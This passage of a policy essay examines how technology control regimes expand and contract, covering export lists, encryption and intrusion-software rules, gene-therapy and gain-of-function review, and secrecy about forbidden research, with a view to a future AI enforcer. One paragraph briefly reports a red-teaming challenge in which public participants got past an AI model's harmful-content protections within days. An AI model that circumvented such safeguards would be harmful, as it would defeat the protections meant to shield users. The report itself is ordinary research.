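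CoCom's lists both grew and shrank. The committee expanded them around the time of the Korean War, cut them significantly in 1954 and 1958, and then changed them little for two decades. In 1990 its members agreed to drop entire categories and replace the industrial list with a much shorter one. The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe was the main reason, but officials also seemed unable to process licence applications fast enough.

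The Australia Group's list of precursors, the ingredients of chemical weapons, began in the 1980s with five chemicals and had 63 by the time the scholar Alexander Kelle counted them. Twenty-four of those were not in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. These figures somewhat overstate the growth, because in 1991 the members made compulsory a longer "warning list" that they had previously applied as they saw fit. The list still covers a tiny fraction of the 75 million known chemicals, since the group concentrates on those that people have used in weapons or tried to buy for them.

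The group's remit grew more. Its founders expected it to deal only with chemicals and to last only until the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. In 1990 they extended it to biology, and the first biological lists covered 18 bacteria, four rickettsias (bacteria that live inside cells), 25 viruses and 14 toxins. The group celebrated its fortieth anniversary in 2025. The missile group similarly extended its controls in 1993 from missiles for nuclear weapons to those for chemical and biological weapons.

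Nuclear controls have mostly grown too. From 2010 to 2013 the Nuclear Suppliers Group reviewed both of its lists and approved 54 of about 120 proposals, only a few of which would have deleted anything. Members wanted the lists to be "non-proliferation proof" and thought that licensing officers could consider economic harm later. This is reasonable for an export list when officials grant most licences, but if listing meant a ban, there would be no later licensing decision in which to consider that harm.

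Wassenaar removes items from its control list fairly often. Its *Summary of Changes* (2021) records two new explosives and a deleted entry on materials processing. According to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater lighting and vision systems because they no longer had any military significance. Members also relaxed the threshold for rechargeable batteries that year, so only those that store more energy for their weight need a licence.

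Large expansions have tended to follow a shock. India's nuclear test in 1974 led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq War led to the Australia Group. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built a secret nuclear programme partly with ordinary industrial equipment that no nuclear list covered. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a dual-use list in 1992. Cuts came when the political threat receded, or when the members that would lose trade had enough influence to insist on them.

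### Catch-all controls

Iraq's purchases showed that a determined buyer can work around a list. Governments responded with catch-all controls, under which an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it may be intended for a weapons programme. The Australia Group adopted such a rule in 2002, the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2003 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

Like the purpose-based ban on chemical weapons, a catch-all covers new technology but requires officials to judge intentions. The length of a list also no longer shows how far the controls reach, because a government could delete half the entries and still stop a suspicious sale of any deleted item.

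Like that ban, it would not stop accidents. A rule against "anything unlisted that may cause a catastrophe" would cover them, but it would be the same as the mandate.

### Encryption

The American government classed cryptography as a munition from 1954. In the 1990s its munitions list covered any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality" of information, a capability that every bank and online shop needs. The government itself had published an encryption standard for civilian use in 1977. Companies could more easily get permission to export weaker products, so many sold foreign customers software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a group of ordinary computers could try them all within days.

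Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court in California agreed that source code was speech. The licensing rule was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that it made people get permission before they spoke.

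At the end of that year the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the dual-use list, which the Commerce Department runs. Exporters still needed licences, and Bernstein had to continue his case. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges also ruled for him, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government lifted most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption.

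The ruling has limited reach. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that it does not bind other courts, that it concerned software used in academic research, and that the appeal judges did not extend the protection to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. (Scher also co-wrote the draft agreement on superintelligence.) It is hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed to the change of policy, because American software companies were also losing sales and anyone abroad could already download strong encryption from the internet.

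The government relaxed its encryption controls in 2000, more than two decades after it set its own civilian encryption standard. Even then, encryption stayed on the lists. Wassenaar still has a section for "information security", with exemptions for most of the products that people buy.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added "intrusion software" to the dual-use list. Journalists and campaigners had found that private companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments, which used them against dissidents. The entry defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that evades a computer's defences and either takes data or makes the computer run someone else's instructions. Exporters would need a licence for the systems that create, deliver or control such software, and for the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

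Security researchers objected that this described their work. A company that tests a bank's defences breaks into its computers with permission, using much the same tools as a criminal. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign product and sends the manufacturer a program demonstrating it might be exporting controlled technology. The product's users would remain exposed while she waited for a licence.

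The EU adopted the wording at the end of 2014. American officials published a draft rule in May 2015, received hundreds of mostly hostile comments, and decided not to go ahead. Instead they asked the other members of Wassenaar to change the text. The officials made little progress in 2016, but in December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technical knowledge that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The members also narrowed the entry on software that controls intrusion tools. The United States adopted the amended controls only in 2021.

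The amendment shows how hard it is to avoid judging purposes. Under Wassenaar's drafting guidelines, experts should avoid "subjective" controls, which treat the same item differently depending on its use. No technical description distinguished intrusion tools used for spying from those used for testing, so the members adopted exemptions based on the exporter's purpose.

Correcting the entry took four years, even though the mistake was in its wording and few governments wanted to obstruct security research. The United States largely avoided the damage because it had not yet adopted the entry.

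### What happened after 2022

Consensus has become much harder to reach since Russia, a member of Wassenaar, invaded Ukraine. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, an account of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that a Russian veto prevented several additions to the Wassenaar list, although all four groups could still make small updates. Their discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check what Russia objected to or why. Members of the missile group also could not agree on a chair, so it held no annual meeting in 2025, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

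American and European officials discussed expelling Russia or continuing without it, an idea that WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, called "Wassenaar minus one". Governments have instead kept the old group and added their own controls. In May 2025, EU member states agreed to control items that had failed to win approval at Wassenaar. These items, including quantum computers and very powerful chips, appeared on the EU list that November as a new "500 series". Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* describes them as the first items added to the list without the agreement of an international group.

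A second batch followed a year later. The 2025 list covered chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 6,000, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). Since 20 November 2026 the list has also covered data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000, if their performance divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. A data-centre chip that scores 3,000 therefore needs a licence if this area is 500 square millimetres, but not if it is 600. The new list also relaxed several thresholds for industrial goods. Norway is expected to copy it, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026), and in October the British government proposed amendments to its own list.

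China, which does not belong to Wassenaar, has its own catalogue of technologies that exporters may not sell abroad or may sell only with a licence. In October 2026 it proposed 40 additions, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including software that generates adaptive malicious code, and 12 concern solar power. Solar panels pose no obvious security threat, so commercial advantage probably played a part. Exporters had to start registering sales at once, before China had finalised the catalogue.

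The United States had earlier tried to identify new technologies by itself, and progress was slow. A 2018 law told the government to find and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That November, the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 very broad fields, including biotechnology, AI and robotics. It did not seek comments on foundational technologies until August 2020, and in 2022 it stopped trying to distinguish them from emerging ones. In 2024 it imposed controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment, with easier terms for countries that had adopted similar rules. Officials faced no foreign veto, but the law required them to identify the dangerous parts of fields that were still changing and in which most work is harmless.

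### Which brakes would a single enforcer lack?

The need for consensus is the most obvious limit on changes to the common lists. If each of Wassenaar's 42 members independently had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to any given proposal, only about 43 per cent of proposals would pass. With a 5 per cent chance, about 12 per cent would pass. Real objections aren't independent, because allies often take the same side, but a little disagreement can still stop many changes.

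A single member can also block an item's removal from the list. Wassenaar has no general rule that entries expire, though it occasionally sets an expiry date for a particular entry and had three of these in 2012. Evans adds that several governments have vetoed every change in a given year to make an unrelated political point. The usual understanding is that a member may add items to its national list but may not drop those on the common one. Consensus therefore limits the growth of the common list more than it limits the growth of controls overall, as the EU's 500 series shows.

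A single enforcer could have corrected the entry on intrusion software in a week, but it could also have imposed the original wording on everyone just as quickly, and the United States would not have been able to wait for a better version. Whether a faster authority makes fewer lasting mistakes depends on whether it listens to the people its rules obstruct. Companies and researchers had influence over the export lists partly because they could persuade their own governments to object. A government might listen because a frustrated company could move abroad, but moving would not let a company escape a global authority's rules.

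One of the main arguments for removing an item would also no longer apply under a global enforcer. Wassenaar's members often relax a control because countries outside the group already sell the product, which makes the control useless as well as expensive. If a worldwide ban worked, there would be no outside sellers, so nobody could use this argument to lift it.

National courts can also limit the growth of control lists. Mark and Scher expect American judges to treat a scheme for classifying AI research as a prior restraint, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A global enforcer would face such a test only if its founders created a court to apply the test or let national courts overrule the enforcer.

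CoCom's officials were also short of time. The backlog of licence applications helped persuade governments to cut the list in 1990, because each unnecessary entry made more work for the people who ran the system. An institution with a limited staff would face some of that pressure. An AI enforcer that could review a million applications overnight would not, and it could easily maintain a very long list.

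## Can a body that reviews hazardous research give up its powers?

Governments have cut their export lists when a political threat receded, but the groups that keep the lists still operate. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, an American panel on genetic engineering, went further and gave up reviewing individual cases in 2019, after more than four decades. It is the best counterexample to the claim that hazard review only ever expands. American policy on dangerous viruses, which has become much broader since 2014, is good evidence for that claim.

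### Genetic engineering, 1974 to 2019

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1974, soon after the method appeared, American researchers published a letter asking colleagues to postpone some of these experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. Soviet scientists carried on, so the pause reduced the research but didn't end it. In 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions that depended on how hazardous an experiment seemed.

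The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. They set out the duties of researchers, their institutions and the government, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014). NIH's main sanction was withdrawing funding. In 1980 an American researcher carried out the first gene transfer experiments on people, in Italy and Israel. He lost his access to NIH funds because he had misled regulators.

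Gene transfer means putting genetic material into a person's cells, usually to treat a disease. The committee went on to review proposals for gene transfer trials, known as protocols, for years. An observer in the 1980s could have concluded that hazard review expands, since a committee set up over concerns about microbes was now examining treatments for patients.

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) lost its power to approve protocols in the 1990s. Brown's *Zooming Through Review* reported at the time that NIH, under its director Harold Varmus, was "quietly moving out of routine clinical-protocol review". But in 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial, and the committee then gained more authority to protect research subjects, according to the journalist Young. BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH on safety, ethics* (2019) describes the committee's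 "decades of waxing and waning authority".

By 2014 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, wanted the committee to see only exceptional protocols. Its *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) proposed federal review only for protocols that raised something new or were beyond the ability of other reviewers.

In April 2019, NIH ended the remaining case reviews and stopped requiring researchers to register their protocols with the agency (NIH, 2019). The committee became the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which discusses the science, safety and ethics of new biotechnologies in general. NIH described this role as closer to the committee's "original mandate".

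### Why the committee could stop

The committee's decisions gradually reduced the need for the committee. If a new protocol resembled an old one, the NIH director could refer local reviewers to the earlier decision. Researchers also come to understand a hazard better over time if they can test it. If they fear that a bacterium carrying a foreign gene will make animals ill, they can give it to mice in a sealed laboratory and see whether the mice get sick.

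Other bodies were also ready to take over. Every trial under the guidelines still needs approval from a local biosafety committee, as NIH explained in 2019, and the FDA was already collecting much of the same information. In a public comment to NIH, a biosafety specialist who had chaired local committees for more than 300 institutions said gene therapy had advanced far enough for federal case review to end. The specialist knew the work very well but was not a neutral judge of whether local committees could manage alone. The same comment mentions just over 500 meetings, on average fewer than two per institution, so some of this review was probably not very local.

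The committee also had little to lose by ending case review. In Brown's account, it had 14 independent scientists and nine public representatives. It advised NIH and had no inspectors of its own to dismiss. An international inspectorate with laboratories and thousands of staff would have much more to lose.

The committee gave up its powers, but researchers still faced review. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a broader policy on all "biohazards", including natural microbes that cause disease in people. The policy would apply to all such laboratory research at any institution that takes NIH money, including projects NIH does not fund. NIH also promises less paperwork for low-risk work, so some scientists might find the broader policy less burdensome.

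### Dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, for example by making a bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals. Scientists do it partly to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

The U.S. government began its own pause in October 2014. MPR News' *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) reported that the government would stop funding new studies that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and had asked scientists to halt current ones voluntarily. The pause covered work that made these viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily among mammals through respiratory droplets, according to the NIH statement in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on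 gain-of-function research*.

In 2017 officials replaced the pause with a framework for reviewing proposals. This eased the restrictions on researchers, who could again get funding for work that passed review. But the reviews continued, and in May 2024 the White House extended special reviews to more studies. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), an extract from a report in *Science*, attributes the change to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. The new rules were still narrower than a 2023 proposal.

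The 2024 policy had lasted only a year when an executive order in May 2025 called for its replacement. The order covered any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause had covered three diseases. It listed seven outcomes, such as making an organism resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects or recreating an extinct one. To count as "dangerous gain-of-function research", a project had to seek or achieve at least one of these outcomes and be capable of causing "significant societal consequences".

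### Who decides which grants are dangerous?

Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), the agency would end its support for such research in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend the rest of its support at least until a new policy was in force, and accept no requests for exceptions. Institutions had until 30 June, 12 days after the notice, to check all their NIH-supported projects.

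A dispute soon broke out inside NIH over how to apply the definition. The director's office had asked the agency's infectious disease institute for projects that could meet the definition. Staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not dangerous. NIH called this assessment inappropriate in a statement that OncoDaily reproduces in *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

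NIH held that the final judgement belonged to a process the White House had yet to design. This is a respectable legal argument, but in practice it meant that the people who knew the projects best could only add projects to the list, not remove them.

The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. It describes them as basic studies of how the bacterium interacts with the immune system, which scientists hoped would suggest new drugs and vaccines. Officials had flagged 12 of them under the clause about resisting treatment or escaping detection. Memoli's letter to the White House listed another 172 awards, in various fields, for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a letter complaining that officials had suspended dozens of grants for work that already received close scrutiny.

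These critics are defending their own members' grants, but the tuberculosis awards do look like false alarms if the aim is to prevent a pandemic. Critics of gain-of-function research were also unhappy. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for the new policy had passed without one, and that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virology. Officials may therefore have raised false alarms while also missing dangerous research.

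### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government released the new policy in July 2026, more than a year after the order. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently bans federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, such as creating mirror organisms. Research that might be of this kind can get federal funding only after an independent body has reviewed it.

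The new federal policy also replaces a list of named organisms with a judgement about risk. A "biological agent" is now any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. Bread mould qualifies, but officials would restrict research on it only if the results could seriously harm society. Institutions that take federal money for the life sciences must check all their life sciences research against the definitions, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

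Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes this because no number of lists could cover everything biologists will come up with. He is probably right about lists, but the new test depends on whether experts would expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which the policy doesn't quantify. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the test anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

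Scientists who fail to recognize and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declare harmless, but no one audits for projects reported unnecessarily. A cautious scientist who is unsure whether a project is dangerous will therefore report it or not propose it.

The independent body was due by 18 October 2026. Two clauses give agencies different deadlines for publishing guidance, 17 November and January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review process are in place. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of ASM, who would rather the country invested in safer facilities and training. The policy may still expand to cover privately funded research. Jones Day (2026) reported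 in mid-November that officials were to explore rules for such research, though stopping it altogether would require a new law.

### What made the difference?

Gene therapy and virology differ most clearly in what happens when something goes wrong. A failed gene therapy harms the patients in the trial, and doctors usually find out. Reviewers can then correct their rules before thousands more people receive the treatment. The feared accident in virology is a pandemic, so reviewers can't wait for one to happen before correcting their rules.

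Gelsinger's death and the COVID-19 pandemic both led to tighter review, although nobody has established that a laboratory caused the pandemic. The gene therapy committee lost its powers again after years without a comparable shock. Much less time has passed since the pandemic, and the suspicion that it began in a Wuhan laboratory remains.

Somebody also has to want the review body's powers narrowed. Patients with fatal diseases and the companies that hoped to treat them had an obvious interest in faster gene therapy trials, but the people who might benefit from a flu experiment don't know who they are. Microbiologists have lobbied on their behalf, with limited success.

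Two cases from one country can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a narrow global enforcer could most easily give up a field if mistakes in it were small and visible and national reviewers were ready to take over. The enforcer would exist for fields where mistakes are large and hard to see. It might reasonably hand back many of the harmless subjects it had included by accident and keep the most dangerous ones permanently.

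### Can a clean record show that research is safe?

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new kind of experiment is hazardous. If hazardous experiments injure somebody 1 time in 100, then 1,000 experiments without an injury reduce the chance to about 1 in 200,000. If hazardous experiments instead start a pandemic 1 time in 10,000, then 1,000 experiments without a pandemic reduce it only to about 9.1 per cent.

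An enforcer that wanted to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below one in a million per experiment would need about 3 million experiments without a disaster. At 1,000 experiments a year, that would take 3,000 years.

Researchers can learn faster by studying the separate steps that lead to a disaster. Suppose a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory once in 1,000 years of work, and one escape in 20 starts a pandemic. The risk of a pandemic is then 1 in 20,000 a year. Laboratories can estimate the escape rate from records of more frequent accidents with much milder germs. Nobody can measure how often an escape would start a pandemic without releasing the virus, so researchers have to estimate it from animal experiments and theory.

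If scientists can show that one step is practically impossible, they don't need to know much about the others. A bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory is fairly safe whatever gene somebody puts into it. This weakness would justify relaxing the rules for a large class of experiments. Scientists can't make the same argument for a virus they have altered specifically to spread.

A clean record is even less informative under a ban. This would be a problem for an AI enforcer too, however intelligent, because it could not observe what would have happened without the ban.

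### When should an AI agreement end?

The same difficulty arises for agreements to limit AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when signatories should relax an agreement that caps training compute, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveys has criteria for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

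Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose, but leave the details open. The conditions include a field of alignment research with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These are sensible conditions, but somebody would have to decide when a consensus was established.

A council of experts could make this decision, but Finke points out that governments might disagree with the council, for instance about how much weight to give unemployment relative to the risk of extinction. A good condition should capture the real risk and leave countries some freedom, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met. Finke thinks these aims conflict because progress in safety research is hard to measure unambiguously.

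Counting accidents would be much easier. People would still use existing AI systems under the agreement, and frequent harm from them would be a good reason not to relax it. The absence of harm would be only weak evidence for relaxing it, since those systems would be less powerful than the ones the agreement prevents. Someone who wanted the restrictions to last could also cause incidents on purpose. Finke still rates the accuracy of this condition as "medium", which seems too high.

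Deliberate attempts to break a system provide better evidence, but they can also mislead. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI model produce harmful content. Nobody found an approach that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Countries that had relaxed a treaty because of the first result would have done so too soon.

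Finke would put off the decision. Restrictions would start at once and last five years, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing them. This partly follows the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed on what to restrict. If the countries could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events, such as an outsider catching up.

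Finke accepts the risk that an agreement meant to prevent extinction could end because negotiators failed to agree, since a country that sees no legal way out is more likely to cheat, or may never sign. That reason would largely disappear under a narrow enforcer with the power to enforce its bans, because nobody could cheat successfully. The enforcer could therefore keep its restrictions for as long as the danger lasted, but it would also lose one of the main pressures to lift them afterwards.

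Finke also suggests that a rule against dangerous capabilities might need no conditions for relaxing it, because it would not use compute as a stand-in for danger. An enforcer could apply this idea to its whole mandate by keeping the ban on catastrophic technology indefinitely and treating each compute limit or forbidden type of experiment as a temporary guess about what is catastrophic. Nobody has yet defined dangerous capabilities well enough to stop people from evading such a rule, so for now the enforcer would have to rely mostly on guesses.

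## Should the list of forbidden research be public?

People can obey or contest the enforcer's bans, whether permanent or provisional, only if they know what the bans cover. If the list is public, scientists can see which projects to avoid and argue that an entry is a mistake, but anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe can also see which projects the experts think could do it. Keeping the list secret withholds that information, but then honest scientists can't follow it, and outsiders can't check whether it has grown beyond the enforcer's mandate.

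The hint could be valuable to an attacker. In the earlier example, one of 10,000 proposals is catastrophic. If the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe proposals, an attacker who can read the list of flagged proposals has only about 100 to search, compared with about 1,000 if the test wrongly flags 10 per cent. Overclassification therefore makes a published list less useful to an attacker, though it places a heavy burden on everyone else.

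### Naming a field and naming a method

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He distinguishes several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a capable team needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker who doesn't know which are the most promising must search for a long time. Bostrom adds that defenders can accidentally shorten this search, because the better they identify the worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

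An entry on the enforcer's list could name a field or a method. "Enriching uranium" names a field, and an attacker would learn nothing from it that he couldn't find in an encyclopedia. An entry that named an unpublished way of enriching uranium cheaply would be an idea hazard even without any details, because he would learn from it that cheap enrichment was possible.

Physicists tried to hide both the field of nuclear fission and particular results during the Second World War. From 1940, Leo Szilard and his colleagues held back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. As Mark and Scher recount, one of these reported that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German physicists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. They already knew about the field, so the useful secret was a single result. Hiding the field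 itself went less well. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

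### Secret from the moment of creation

American law has kept a whole field of research secret since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The law's "restricted data" category now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material for them, and on using that material to generate energy, except what officials have declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as somebody comes up with it, without an official having to classify it. The rule covers university scientists as well as government employees.

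Under this default-deny rule for information, the law openly names the field, and everything in it stays secret until officials release it. Congress relaxed the rule in 1954 so that companies could develop nuclear power, and made it easier to declassify data that posed no "undue risk". The Department of Energy keeps a running list of what it has released.

Only one court has directly considered the born-secret rule, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to print Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It", and the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it. The judge agreed, reasoning that free speech is worth little to people whose lives the information might endanger. Then a newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter describing how the bomb worked. The government dropped the case before any higher court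 had ruled on the question, and the magazine published the article.

To win its order, the government had to tell the court that the article contained real secrets. Until then, readers would have had little reason to trust a journalist's account of how to build a hydrogen bomb. According to Mark and Scher, officials often choose not to prosecute leaks because a public trial could confirm the leaked information or reveal more. An enforcer with a secret list would face this problem whenever someone challenged one of its bans in open court.

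### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications case by case. If the head of a government agency with an interest in an invention decides that disclosing it would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). While the order lasts, the Patent Office will not publish the application or grant a patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention. An order normally runs for a year, but the agency can renew it as often as it thinks necessary.

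According to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force at the end of fiscal 2024, up from 5,445 at the end of fiscal 2013.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
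| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

Over the five years, officials lifted about one order for every eight they imposed, so having to renew orders does not seem to restrain them much. It is impossible to tell from the totals whether the orders were justified. Most orders cover inventions the government helped fund (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), and the Navy and Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, so the rise may simply reflect more military research.

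Secrecy orders on private inventors who had no government support, known as "John Doe" orders, are more troubling. There were 21 in fiscal 2013. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought they might violate the right to free speech, but nobody seemed to have challenged one in court.

The government also keeps its criteria secret. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out that the public therefore could not know the scope of invention secrecy. The most recent public list of sensitive categories dates from 1971.

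An inventor who receives a secrecy order at least learns what she must not disclose. Nobody else learns this, so a second inventor might spend years on the same device before getting an order of his own. Secrecy orders also come too late for an enforcer that wants to prevent an experiment, because the invention already exists when the inventor applies for a patent. To warn a scientist privately in time, the enforcer would have to know what she was planning, so every scientist in the field might have to submit her plans.

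### What American courts would demand

Mark and Scher conclude that if the United States classified AI research as it classifies nuclear research, a ban on publishing it would be a "classic prior restraint" on speech, which courts presume is unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government must show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, and an appeal to national security is not enough by itself. This test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified Defense Department study.

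Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities when the government went to court in 1979 to block a publication. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of AI's danger, and that no clear precedent allowed a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. They still think classifying dangerous AI research is sound policy, and they advise Congress to write a justification for the restraint into the law.

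This test fits badly with the threshold rule for an enforcer. If the possible loss is large enough, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is enough reason to block a technology, but at those odds no official could honestly tell a judge that disaster would surely follow. A court might make an exception for a small chance of a billion deaths. If it did not, an enforcer that answered to American judges could stop few publications in the United States.

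Licensing would be easier to defend. Mark and Scher expect courts to let the government require AI companies to get approval before releasing a model, if the licensing system has clear standards, makes prompt decisions, lets companies go to court, and makes the government justify any refusal. People who stand to lose something valuable are generally entitled to notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker, though officials may act first in an emergency, as when they seize diseased food. An entirely secret list could not meet these conditions because nobody could read its standards.

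### Designs between open and secret

The authority could publish broad categories of restricted research and keep the details in a confidential annex. Scientists would need permission only for projects that fell within a category. But a category hides a dangerous method only if it also contains many harmless ones, so secrecy can make a narrow ban broader than the danger requires. If a category contains 1,000 projects and only one is dangerous, an attacker gets a much poorer clue than he would from a category of ten, but 999 harmless projects also need permission.

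Researchers who need to ask whether their work is forbidden could get a confidential advance ruling. A scientist would describe her project, and officials would compare it with the annex and tell her to proceed, change the plan or stop. If they told her to stop, she would learn that one entry exists, but she would already have thought of most of it herself. Similarly, the Research Controls division in the draft agreement on superintelligence would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries. The authority could publish its approvals and the number of refusals to show how strict it was. It would have to limit questions to identified laboratories with real projects, or the service could reveal too much of the list.

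Someone independent still has to check the annex for mistakes. The authority could show it to a panel of outside scientists and judges with security clearance and the power to order entries removed. The panel would have to be small to limit leaks. Suppose each person who knows the list has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any year. With 100 people, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent a year, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the AI research they want to restrict. The authority could not brief them all and expect the list to stay secret.

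Choosing the panel would be awkward too. Bostrom warns that scholars are likely to think their own field deserves support, and suggests bringing in outsiders. But he also quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that many insiders get most of their power from access to secrets, so they see publication as a threat. Reviewers from other fields who served short terms might avoid the worst of both biases. The panel should probably publish its decisions but not a full record of its debates. Bostrom cites a study that found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts had discouraged dissent on the committee that sets American interest rates.

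Delayed publication would suit temporary dangers. A flaw in widely used software, for example, might need to stay secret only until engineers had fixed it. The authority would have to publish each secret entry on a set date unless the panel agreed to an extension. If the authority could grant its own extensions, the dates might do little to limit secrecy, as the record of invention secrecy suggests.

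The most ingenious design comes from DNA synthesis. A company that makes DNA to order should check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. But if every company had the list, it would soon cease to be secret, and if companies sent their orders to whoever kept the list, they would reveal their customers' research. SecureDNA, a free screening system, uses cryptography to compare the two without revealing either:

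1. The company's computer divides the order into short pieces and turns each piece into a number, h.
2. It disguises h by raising it to a random power, r, and sends the result to a group of key servers, which can't work out what h was.
3. The servers raise what they receive to the power of a secret key, k, and send it back. Each server holds only part of the key, so none of them can do this alone.
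4. The company removes its own disguise and is left with h to the power k, a fingerprint that it could not have made without the servers.
5. It sends the fingerprint to a database of dangerous sequences, stored as fingerprints made with the same key, and learns whether there is a match.

For example, if h is 2, r is 3 and k is 5, the company sends 8 and the servers return 32,768. The cube root of that is 32, which is 2 to the power 5. Anyone could work out the secret key from numbers this small, so the real system uses a form of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to recover it.

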